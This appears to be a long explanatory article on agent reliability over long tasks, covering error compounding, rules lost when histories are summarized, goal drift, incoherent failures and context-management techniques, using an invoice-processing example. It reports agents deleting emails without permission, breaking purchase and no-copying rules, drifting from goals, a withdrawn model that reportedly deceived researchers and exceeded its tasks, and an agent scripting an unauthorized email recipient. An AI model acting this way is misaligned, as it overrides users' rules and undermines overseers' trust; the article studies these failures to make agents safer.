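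The published breakdowns divide failures by type of work and by model, not by length, so they don't demonstrate this. Overall, planning errors, such as doing subtasks in the wrong order or leaving one out, made up 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. "Memory limitation", where the agent no longer has access to something it saw earlier, made up 18% and 2% respectively. Claude failed far more often by misjudging the state of its environment, for instance by not noticing that a command had been refused.

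If the labels are right, an overfull context directly caused only a minority of the failures. But the labels are uncertain. The researchers compared the language model's judgments with a person's on only 40 runs, though agreement was good. Errors that build up over a run account for only 0.1% of failures in operating-system tasks and none elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that agents often carry mistakes forward. The figure is probably so low because a bad plan whose effects spread through the run counts as a planning error. Some of the paper's charts also name older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beside the same failure counts.

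### Human time and the number of steps

Khanal and colleagues, who sorted tasks by human time, ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs with two harnesses. With the simpler harness, average success fell at first and then levelled off:

| Time a person would need | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
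| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% |

The drop in scores on longer tasks depends almost entirely on the type of work. On a scale that gives partial credit, scores in software engineering fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest, while scores in document processing hardly changed, going from 0.74 to 0.71. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same duration. This difference in scores would be expected if more steps make agents less reliable, though the two kinds of work also differ in other ways.

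The harness may have added to the decline because it stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens. An agent resends its history with every call, so a long run can reach that limit even if the agent makes no mistakes.

The second harness let the agent save notes, which then appeared in every later prompt. On tasks of more than half an hour, the notes clearly helped none of the ten models and hurt six. Taking notes uses up steps and lengthens the context, so this result can't separate their effects either.

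Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than the p^n model predicts, because an agent that has made a mistake tends to make more. Their examples are two of the weaker models, but eight of the ten models did better than predicted. They calculate the prediction by treating tasks in the 30-minute to 2-hour group as four times as long as those in the shortest group and raising the short-task success rate to the fourth power. DeepSeek V3, for instance, was predicted to fall from 93% to 74% but fell only to 85%.

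### How accuracy and the hazard rate can both fall

That slow decline agrees with Hamilton's fits to METR's data, in which the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. Mittal describes what seems to be the opposite, a hazard that rises during a run. In the longer runs, the share of correct steps dropped from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

The two findings are compatible because the hazard rate covers only runs that have not failed yet, while Mittal's figure also includes runs that have already gone wrong. Mittal notes that agents rarely recover from an error. As in Serval's counting task, one wrong ledger balance can make later steps wrong even if the model makes no new mistakes.

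A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate fall, as it may in METR's data, while accuracy falls too. Suppose that half of an agent's runs are easy, with a 0.1% chance of a first mistake at each step, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. Every step after a mistake counts as wrong. In runs of 90 steps, this gives:

| | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps (first 30 and last 30) | 74% | 48% |
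| Chance of a first mistake (first step and last step) | 2.6% | 0.2% |

Accuracy falls because a growing share of runs contain a mistake, even though the agent's chance of making a new mistake on a given task stays the same.

Mittal's figures therefore don't establish that agents become more likely to make a first mistake as a run goes on. First errors tended to come about a third of the way through, which is earlier than we would expect if the risk were rising. Mittal has released the raw runs, so anyone could check this by measuring, at each step, how often runs with no mistakes so far go wrong. Agents may still become less reliable during a run, since self-conditioning had that effect in models that did not reason before answering.

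The toolqa results are better evidence of a rising hazard, because every hop is the same kind of operation. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of the eight-hop chains. At a constant hazard rate, it would have succeeded on about 75% of the 16-hop chains, but it succeeded on only 13%. Llama-3.3-70B also did much worse than a constant rate would predict. The context grew with every hop, so the cause could still be context rot. These are also old models with few runs each.

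METR's falling hazard rate comes from comparing different tasks, so it is not evidence that an agent becomes less likely to get an invoice wrong after handling 100 correctly.

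## Forgotten instructions, drifting goals and erratic failures

An agent can get every figure right and still do something its user has forbidden. Suppose the company lets the invoice agent release payments and instructs it in the first message never to pay without a purchase order. The agent obeys for 150 invoices. Invoice 151 has no purchase order but otherwise looks fine, and the agent pays it.

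The agent could have stopped following the rule for several reasons. By invoice 151, about 300,000 tokens of invoices and records separate the rule from the agent's next action, and the model may give the later text more weight. If the harness has replaced the history with a summary, the rule may no longer be in the context. If the first 150 invoices all had purchase orders, the context holds 150 examples of paying and none of refusing, which may also make the agent more likely to pay the next invoice.

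### Rules outweighed by later text

As a conversation grows, models' compliance with prohibitions seems to decline more than their compliance with requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in a scripted conversation about a failing web application. At the second turn, each model read a policy file with three requirements, such as including the incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long report on the incident, and software checked the report against all eight rules.

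Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included the incident number every time. Gamage had rule-by-rule results for four models, and three showed this pattern. The fourth, Google's Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule. The contexts peaked at about 35,000 tokens, a small fraction of what current models accept.

This difference could mislead anyone who monitors an agent by checking for something its output must include. An invoice agent might still put the right reference number on every payment after it has stopped requiring purchase orders.

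Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention, but the evidence for that is mixed. As dilution would predict, failures rose with the number of tokens and not with the number of turns. But in the two models used to separate length from content, most of the harm came from the content of the added text, which described cloud-computing tools. Neither model was among the four with rule-by-rule results. Another possible reason is that a required phrase appears in every reply, so the model keeps seeing it in the history, while obeying a prohibition adds no such reminder.

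All eight rules were about formatting, because software can check it exactly. Models strongly tend to use bullet points in reports, so a rule about payments might hold up better than a rule against bullet points. Gamage names testing such operational rules as the next experiment.

### Rules lost in summaries

Compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, can drop a rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lost in Context Compaction* after an agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, in February 2026, although she had told it to confirm before acting. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until they said so. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the harness summarized the history at 100,000 tokens. Afterwards, when the user sent a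 message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions.

The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had lost the rule, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it. Repeating the rule straight after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also misdescribe the task. In one session, it turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails.

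*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested more directly whether the missing rule causes the violations. Each task gave the agent a rule, such as a $100 limit on purchases, then other work, and finally a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke a rule. After the history was summarized once, they did so in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Models that never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs.

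Chen then gave GLM-5.1 a summary that omitted the rule, and the model broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen added the rule back to the same summary, the model never broke it. This is good evidence that omitting the rule caused the violations.

The size of the effect depends on how short the summary is. When Chen allowed 300 words, the rule stayed in the summary 88% of the time and models broke it in 7% of runs. With a limit of 15 words, which few companies would use to summarize a day's work, the figures were 23% and 28%.

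Violations rose most for rules specific to one company, by 50 percentage points after a summary, compared with 6 points for general safety norms such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models learn in training to refuse requests that violate these norms, so they need no reminder. They are unlikely to have learned that a particular company never pays without a purchase order.

Where the company puts the rule also matters. Many harnesses don't summarize the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions. In a smaller test with three models, violations did not rise when the rules were in that message. They rose by 33 to 50 points when Chen put the same rules in a user's message, a memory entry or a tool's output.

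Chen's tasks were short and artificial, but Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex on programming jobs that ran for hours. One job was to recreate a program under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the prompt for writing summaries asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary draws on the one before, so a lost rule rarely returns. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, while Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

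These losses did not explain the cheating, which in these runs began before the first summary. The researchers suggest that the cheating may even have caused the losses, since an agent in the middle of breaking a rule has little reason to write the rule down.

Salle and colleagues also extracted 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions in which a person worked with an agent. Summaries kept 81% of these instructions. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what not to do or touch. A summary is meant to let the work continue, which it can do without the prohibitions. An agent can also see from the half-finished program what the user wanted built, but not which files the user wanted left alone.

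In the broader tests that accompanied the inbox experiment, summaries kept only 17% of rules on average. Many of those histories were separate conversations on similar topics joined together, and a rule from the first may look irrelevant by the hundredth. But even in coding histories that weren't joined this way, no method kept more than 29%. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were small, so the rate for a leading model is probably higher. When a small model copied the user's rules into a separate list and the harness attached that list to each summary, more than 90% of the rules were preserved.

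### Habits that override a goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. In one setup, the agent's real goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it first had to maximize profits until the fund reached a set size. It then had to notice this, start buying low-emission stocks and sell the others.

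A drift score measured how far the agent's choices differed from those of the same model in a run without the profit phase. For example, a model that put 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks without a profit phase, and 60% after one, would score 0.2.

Longer profit phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens. It failed to sell some of the old ones only in the hardest conditions. All the agents were worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Similarly, an invoice agent that learns halfway through a batch that a supplier is fraudulent might stop approving that supplier's invoices but fail to cancel payments it has already scheduled.

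To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so the distance between the goal and the decision was not the main cause. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, and drift grew with the number of random replies. This suggests that agents continue the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, much as the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment continued a list of wrong sums. However, an agent that copies random text can't trade at all, and the score counts that as complete drift. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

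Newer models resist drift better, but they can still inherit it from other models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with models from 2025. Over 30 rounds of messages that pressed the agents to abandon their goal, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading tests. Other models often identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks.

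A company creates the same situation when it moves a half-finished job to a better model and gives it the whole history. The better model may then continue the weaker model's habits.

Drift does not always lead to worse conduct. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents rules that favoured one value over another and planted code comments that favoured the opposite. One rule told the agent to skip a repeated security check to save time. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth of 12 tasks it was adding the check in every run. It hardly drifted when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

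A rule against paying without a purchase order favours caution, so agents may follow it more reliably than a rule that asks them to take a risk. But this depends on the model, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke a privacy rule when comments argued that personal data was useful. The experiment also can't separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more pressure, because each new task could bring more comments.

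### Bias, variance and incoherence

How to detect and limit an agent's rule-breaking depends on whether it would break the rule again. If it pays invoice 151 in one run and refuses it in the next, comparing the runs reveals the problem, and a cap on each payment limits the damage. If its goal has instead drifted to clearing the queue, it would pay in both runs, so the comparison would not reveal the problem, and it might split the payment in two to get around the cap.

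Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure becomes more common as tasks get longer and models more capable. They ran each model many times on the same question and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

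incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the correct payment is €1,000, and three agents each process the same invoice many times:

| Payments | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always €1,100 | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Half €1,000, half €1,200 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Half €900, half €1,100 | 0 | 10,000 | 100% |

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities.

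They scored the software repairs by which automatic tests the agent's code passed. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. Across many tests, incoherence is the chance that a new attempt would pass a test the agent has just failed.

On all these tasks, failures were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so the team also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average but considerably more incoherent. But when the team gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Attempts may therefore run long partly because the model has become confused.

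Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. On easy questions, their remaining mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they tended to be more erratic, though this trend was noisy. The team also trained small models of various sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their consistent errors (bias) shrank faster than their erratic ones (variance), so they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

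Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance without affecting bias. Ten answers would cut the variance to a tenth. But this works only before an action takes effect, because an agent can't average payments it has already sent.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

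### Disputes over the measure

RobertM criticised that prediction in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objecting that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure the error's size. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent but could still pursue harmful goals. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that having a model with so little bias would put us in a much better position, and that simple definitions and measured trends predict the behaviour of very advanced systems better than thought experiments do.

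The reply is reasonable if the bias is small in every situation that matters, but the tests measure the bias only on the questions asked. A model that was hiding a harmful aim could answer those questions correctly. RobertM complains that the paper basically assumes such deception doesn't happen.

A commenter on the same post asks how agents could be getting less coherent while METR's time horizons keep growing. The two trends are compatible because an agent can fail less often while a larger share of its failures are erratic.

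*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the paper's experiments do not settle its conclusion, because the main experiment sorts questions by how long models reasoned about them. The paper's comparison of attempts at the same question partly answers this objection, but it can't show that the extra reasoning caused the inconsistency.

Bias on these tests is also different from a wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has probably learned a wrong fact. The February blog post by Hägele and colleagues nevertheless contrasts incoherence with "systematic misalignment", the pursuit of unintended goals. The paper is more careful, warning that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve.

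Failures caused by rules lost in summaries have features of both categories. In the inbox experiment, a quarter of the summaries kept the rule, so the agent's behavior varied between sessions and would count as erratic. Within a single session, though, an agent whose summary had lost the rule could delete ten emails in a row, as if deletion were its goal. Comparing separate sessions could expose this failure, but the agent might miss it when checking its own work because it no longer has the rule.

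### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the reasons were that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement, especially in working without human help.

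These accounts contain no evidence that the behaviour became more likely as tasks got longer, or that the model had lost its instructions when it overstepped. To establish a link with task length, OpenAI would have to compare short and long tasks of similar difficulty. Longer tasks would produce more incidents even if the model's tendency to overstep at each step never changed. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of overstepping at each step would do so at least once in about 10% of 1,000-step runs.

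## Keeping the context small

When the invoice agent reaches invoice 200, its context holds about 400,000 tokens. The agent needs perhaps 3,000 of them: the rules, the running total and the five steps on the current invoice. Almost all the rest is unnecessary, but an earlier invoice can turn out to matter, for instance if the same supplier has billed twice for one delivery. Any method of keeping the context small relies on guesses about what the agent will need later, and some of those guesses will be wrong.

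Developers still need to select what goes into the context, even with larger context windows. Breunig recalls that when million-token windows arrived in 2024, many developers hoped to put everything in the context and let the model pick out what was relevant. But a single error in the context can misdirect a model for a long time. In his favourite example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing an old Pokémon game and spent many hours looking for tea, an item the player needs only in a later remake.

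*You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a context can be long. When the agent has done a lot, the harness can delete or summarize parts of the history. When the source material is huge, it is better not to load most of it.

### What each technique keeps and loses

The simplest technique is to delete old tool output. The harness keeps the record that the agent opened invoice 12 but removes the text of the invoice. Since no model rewrites anything, this can't introduce a false statement, and the agent can open the file again. But without invoice 12 in view, the agent probably won't notice that invoice 163 charges for the same delivery, so it will have no reason to reopen the file. Truncation, a cruder version, drops the oldest messages entirely.

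*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several open-source harnesses, including OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, compact the context whenever it exceeds a set budget. A summary can preserve conclusions that deletion would lose, such as "supplier 31 always bills in dollars". It can also distort or drop them, as it often does with the user's rules.

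An agent can also write notes in a file, which survives even if the harness clears the whole history. After that, the agent has only what it wrote down. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes an environment for training this skill, in which an agent makes a series of purchases for a customer over six sessions. The environment clears the transcript between sessions, so the agent must write down the customer's requirements and what it has already bought.

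With retrieval on demand, the context holds only references, such as file names and invoice numbers, and the agent loads the text when a step needs it. The full text stays in storage, but the agent depends on its searches to find it, and wrong results tend to closely resemble the right ones. Hong and colleagues replaced a long chat history with a 300-token extract. Their experiment shows how much retrieval could help at best, because the researchers picked out the right parts themselves.

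A subagent saves space in the main agent's context by reading material in its own. Suppose it checks the 300-page building invoice, which takes up 120,000 tokens, and returns a 200-token report. The main agent's context grows by only 200 tokens, but the main agent can't see how the subagent reached its verdict. Information can also be lost when the main agent hands over the task, as happened when a subagent received a new exchange rate without its source.

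Context folding is a variation on this. The agent in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* has two extra tools, "branch" and "return". It calls "branch" with a description of a subtask, then works on that subtask in a separate stretch of context. When it calls "return" with a message about the outcome, the harness removes the intermediate steps and keeps only the message. Unlike an ordinary subagent, a branch starts with everything in the main context, so the agent doesn't have to explain the job from scratch. Folding happens when the agent considers a subtask finished, whereas compaction happens whenever the context fills up, which may be partway through a subtask.

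### What a shorter context gains

In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) gave a small DeepSeek model a list of 64 multiplication problems to solve in order. No problem depended on another, so the model could safely forget its earlier work. This resembles the invoice task when the agent judges each invoice separately.

In one uninterrupted run, it got fewer than 5% of the last problems right. The researchers then cut its reasoning every 2,048 tokens and let it continue from the original list and at most 256 tokens of carried-over text:

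| What the model carried over | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything (no cuts) | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens, word for word | 74.0% |
| A summary by an untrained model, and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| A summary by a trained model, and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| An exact statement of progress written by a program, and the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

Most of the gain came from the cuts, and the untrained summary was no better than copying the last few lines. Unanswered problems counted as wrong, so part of the gain came from the model continuing instead of stalling. The best result came from a program that listed the finished problems and the current one. An accounts department could do the same, since ordinary software can identify which rows of the spreadsheet already have a verdict.

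Most work has no such program to track it, so Cao and Xie trained a model to write better summaries. Their idea was that a model still reasons well when its context is short, so its behaviour there can serve as the standard. They let a model reason about a problem for 4,096 tokens and sampled eight ways in which it might continue. They then replaced most of the reasoning with a candidate summary and measured how much less likely each token of those continuations became:

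change = ln P(token, given the summary) − ln P(token, given the full reasoning)

If the model gives a token a probability of 80% with the full reasoning and 20% with the summary, the change is −1.39. The training rewarded summaries that kept this drop small. It gave more weight to tokens that the model could not predict from the last stretch of text alone, because otherwise the summarizer would have learned to just copy that stretch. The method needs no correct answers and no stronger model to learn from.

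The gains were modest in mathematics. With 32,000 tokens for reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 40.4% of 220 competition problems in an uninterrupted run, 45.0% with untrained summaries and 46.5% with trained ones. With 128,000 tokens, the trained summaries were 8 points ahead of the uninterrupted run but no longer ahead of the untrained ones.

Training mattered more in puzzles. On Futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, the model scored 45.2% without interruption, 34.2% with untrained summaries and 46.1% with trained ones. A poor summary can therefore do more harm than a long context. In the multiplication task, 90.0% of trained summaries listed the finished problems, compared with 51.8% of untrained ones. One untrained summary contained only the problem in progress, and the model stopped after solving it, as if the whole list were finished.

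When Cao and Xie rewarded a summarizer only for staying within its length limit, accuracy on one set of competition problems fell to 48.1%, from 55.3% with untrained summaries, so the advantage of the trained summaries did not come from brevity. All these tests used small models that reasoned in text without tools, so they provide little evidence about how much a leading agent would gain.

The folding experiments did use tools. The researchers compared three ways of running Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, on 150 research questions and 500 software repairs. One agent kept its full history, up to 327,000 tokens. The other two worked within 32,000 tokens, using either summaries or folding. The table shows success before and after the same standard reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes:

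| Method | Research, before | Research, after | Software, before | Software, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Summaries | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Folding | 42.0% | 56.7% | 49.2% | 56.4% |

Before training, both ways of keeping the context small did worse than keeping everything. After training, folding answered four more research questions correctly and completed five fewer software repairs than keeping everything. The two performed about equally, but folding used a tenth of the context.

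Folding took a clear lead only after training designed for it. The training penalized the agent for doing bulky work in the main context once that context was half full, for straying from the subtask in a branch, and for failed tool calls. Scores rose to 62.0% in research and 58.0% in software. But the agent also made nearly twice as many tool calls as the trained full-history agent, so its lead may be partly due to searching more. In software, 74% more tool calls came with an improvement of 0.6 points.

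Changing only the harness's rules for managing context, without training the model, also seems to raise scores by a few points. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model study its own runs and revise what enters the context, what the harness keeps and what subagents receive. After two rounds, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 3.0 to 4.6 points higher in three tests on tasks not used in the revisions. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the first round raised one of those three scores and lowered the other two, but after the second round its overall scores in all three tests were higher than at the start.

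In *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, Voss (2026) reports larger gains from a test attributed to Anthropic, in which clearing stale context improved performance by 29% over 100 turns and adding a memory tool raised the gain to 39%. According to an editor's note in the article, these figures still need verification.

### What a shorter context costs

Min and colleagues tested the effect of smaller context budgets on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated applications. As the budget shrank, MiniMax-M3, an open Chinese model, succeeded less often, even though a small context should do relatively little harm on AppWorld because an agent can ask the application again for a fact it has lost. The model also became less consistent, sometimes failing tasks that it had previously solved in both of two runs. The decline was largest on tasks that needed more steps.

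With a budget of about 4,000 tokens, the results on 168 further tasks were:

| What the agent could see | Average success | Solved in both runs | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 77.4% | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, OpenClaw's instructions | 71.4% | 59.5% | 87.7% | 60.3% |
| Most recent messages only | 63.7% | 53.0% | 92.1% | 33.3% |
| Summaries, improved instructions | 77.1% | 67.3% | 94.7% | 63.5% |

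Mittal found something similar in a task where the agent could not look anything up again. But 4,000 tokens is a tight budget, enough for only two invoices in the running example. The harness in the inbox experiment waited until 100,000 tokens, so the typical loss is probably smaller.

Missing facts are only part of the explanation. The researchers restored the same application state at 590 points where a compaction had occurred and let the agent continue with either the recent history or the summary. With the summary, the agent's next action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail, and the agent soon began repeating calls it had already made.

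They also examined the moment just before the agent finished a task. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the tightest they tested at that point, the model ended the task in 67% of samples when it had the full history but in only 45% when it had the summary. An invoice agent working from a summary might start rechecking invoices.

Summaries seem to convey recent events worst. Min and colleagues compared an agent's choice of next action from a summarized history with its choice from the full history, on a scale from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different). The difference was 0.15 when they kept the newest exchanges word for word after the old summary, 0.23 when they merged those exchanges into a new summary, and 0.29 when they left them out. By this measure, merging preserved less than half of the newest exchanges' influence. A harness that must summarize would therefore do well to keep the latest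 few steps word for word.

The improved instructions in the table came from a similar comparison. Starting from the same state, the researchers counted blocked and repeated actions after each of several summaries. They then showed a model the best and worst summaries, and it used them to rewrite the instructions. The new instructions helped another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, even more. It succeeded on 46.1% of tasks with OpenClaw's instructions, 84.5% with the improved ones and 82.7% with its full history. A company could gain a lot from testing this one prompt. However, the method detects only problems that lead to blocked or repeated actions, so it may miss a wrong amount in a summary.

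Compaction can also fail completely without anyone noticing. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure during the training of a command-line agent at Tencent. The context budget did not fit the summary length the harness requested, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated completed work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limit.

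Training still produced runs and rewards as usual, so a team that looked only at run length might have thought the agents were being thorough, or tried to penalize long runs. Neither response would have fixed the lost history. An agent that can release payments could pay a supplier twice if it repeats finished work.

### Sessions that continue from task to task

Most tests clear everything between tasks, but a company may let one session run for weeks. Voss describes *No Reset*, a 2026 paper by Romain Froger and colleagues. It turns two existing tests, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which the conversation, memory, files and earlier actions carry over. Agents that did well on separate tasks did noticeably worse in these sequences.

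Froger and colleagues then trained agents on whole sequences of tasks. In ordinary training, an agent isn't penalized for leaving a mess at the end of a task, because the next task starts fresh. In a sequence, the mess makes later tasks harder, so the agent can learn to avoid it. According to Voss, this training made agents more reliable in continuous operation, including on kinds of tasks they hadn't trained on. The article gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell how much of the lost reliability the training restored.

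Carrying things over from one task to the next can also help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares five agents on the same research tasks with and without a reset between tasks. All five reached good solutions sooner on average without resets, but the effect on their final results varied widely between agents and types of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved enough to come close to Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were well ahead of it with resets.

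Whether to reset may depend on the state of the work. *LongDS-Bench* reset the environment once during a long data analysis and compared the later answers with those from a run without a reset. The reset helped when the original run was doing badly and hurt when it was doing well. This could be because a reset removes both bad and good intermediate results, but chance would produce some of the same pattern. The paper grouped tasks by how well the original run did on the same later answers, and a second attempt after an unusually bad run tends to be better even without a reset.

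The agents in that study also took about four fewer steps per request late in a task than early on, relying more on what they had already built. This saves work if the earlier results are right, but it makes the agent less likely to notice if they are wrong.

Notes could preserve useful lessons across a reset, but agents don't necessarily write useful notes on their own. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post apparently written by an AI agent, summarizes a test in which grid puzzles disappear for a while and return with new inputs. When three harnesses running GPT-6 Luna chose what to write down, their notes reduced the cost by almost nothing. One harness loaded its notes on nearly every one of 175 returns, but they contained only general advice. When the researchers told the harnesses to save one working program for each puzzle, the notes eliminated 17% to 62% of the cost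 that good notes could have avoided.

### A handoff after invoice 120

Suppose the harness clears the invoice agent's context after 120 invoices, when it holds 240,000 tokens, and a new session continues from a note. The note needs the rules, the finished items by ID, the open items and the evidence behind any figure that later work depends on:

| Part of the note | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
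| Rules | Follow the payment policy | Never pay an invoice without a purchase order. Do not edit the invoices. Write verdicts in the December spreadsheet. |
| Finished | About 120 invoices done | INV-001 to INV-117, and INV-119 |
| Open | A few need follow-up | INV-118: no delivery record found, asked the warehouse on 3 December. INV-120: purchase order matches, delivery record not yet opened. |
| Evidence | Total so far is about €412,000 | Total €412,386.20, the sum of the 118 finished rows. Each row names the invoice page and purchase order line it came from. |

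Such a note might take 500 tokens, about 0.2% of what it replaces. Software can copy the rules from the original assignment and read the finished IDs from the spreadsheet, so the model only has to describe the open items.

Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, uses a similar invoice task to explain why a summary is a poor place to keep the assignment. A summary such as "Finish reconciling the invoices" omits where the agent should put its report and whether it may change the invoices. Zava recommends storing the assignment in a record that the agent can read but not edit, and reloading it after every reset.

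The harness can test the note before the agent continues, and the easiest checks don't require a model. The 118 finished invoices, 2 open ones and 80 not yet started should add up to 200, with no ID appearing twice. The finished IDs should match the rows that contain verdicts, the total should match the sum of those rows, and the rules should match the assignment word for word.

The harness can then start a trial session from the note, with the payment and email tools disconnected, and check what the agent tries first. The agent should open the delivery record for INV-120 or look for a reply about INV-118. If it opens INV-001, the note has failed. Two invented situations are also worth trying. In one, an invoice has no purchase order, and the agent should refuse to pay it. In the other, the spreadsheet already contains all 200 verdicts, and the agent should stop. The harness should repeat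 each trial, because an unreliable agent can easily pass once.

Zava suggests that companies test the agent before using it on real invoices, by forcing a context reset in a test copy of the system just before the agent would use a tool. The tester runs this once with the original approval in place, when the agent should continue, and once after withdrawing a permission it needs, when it should stop and give a reason. As a warning, Zava cites an incident from OpenAI's reports on its own agents. In October, an agent whose context had been reset took up an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to a message, but never ran them. One incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

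If a note fails a test, the harness should keep the old context and try again, or stop and call the bookkeeper, instead of continuing with a fragment as Tencent's did. A note can pass every test and still contain the €15,400 that the agent misread on invoice 40, because the spreadsheet and the total both include that figure. Finding the error requires opening invoice 40 at the page named in its spreadsheet row.

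## Splitting a task into smaller ones

A company can avoid a long context by splitting the task into shorter runs. It might give each of the 200 invoices to a fresh agent, or end the run after every 20 invoices and check the results before starting another. Splitting keeps each context small, but the same amount of work still has to go right. How much it helps depends mostly on what happens between runs, such as whether the company checks the results.

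### The arithmetic of splitting and checking

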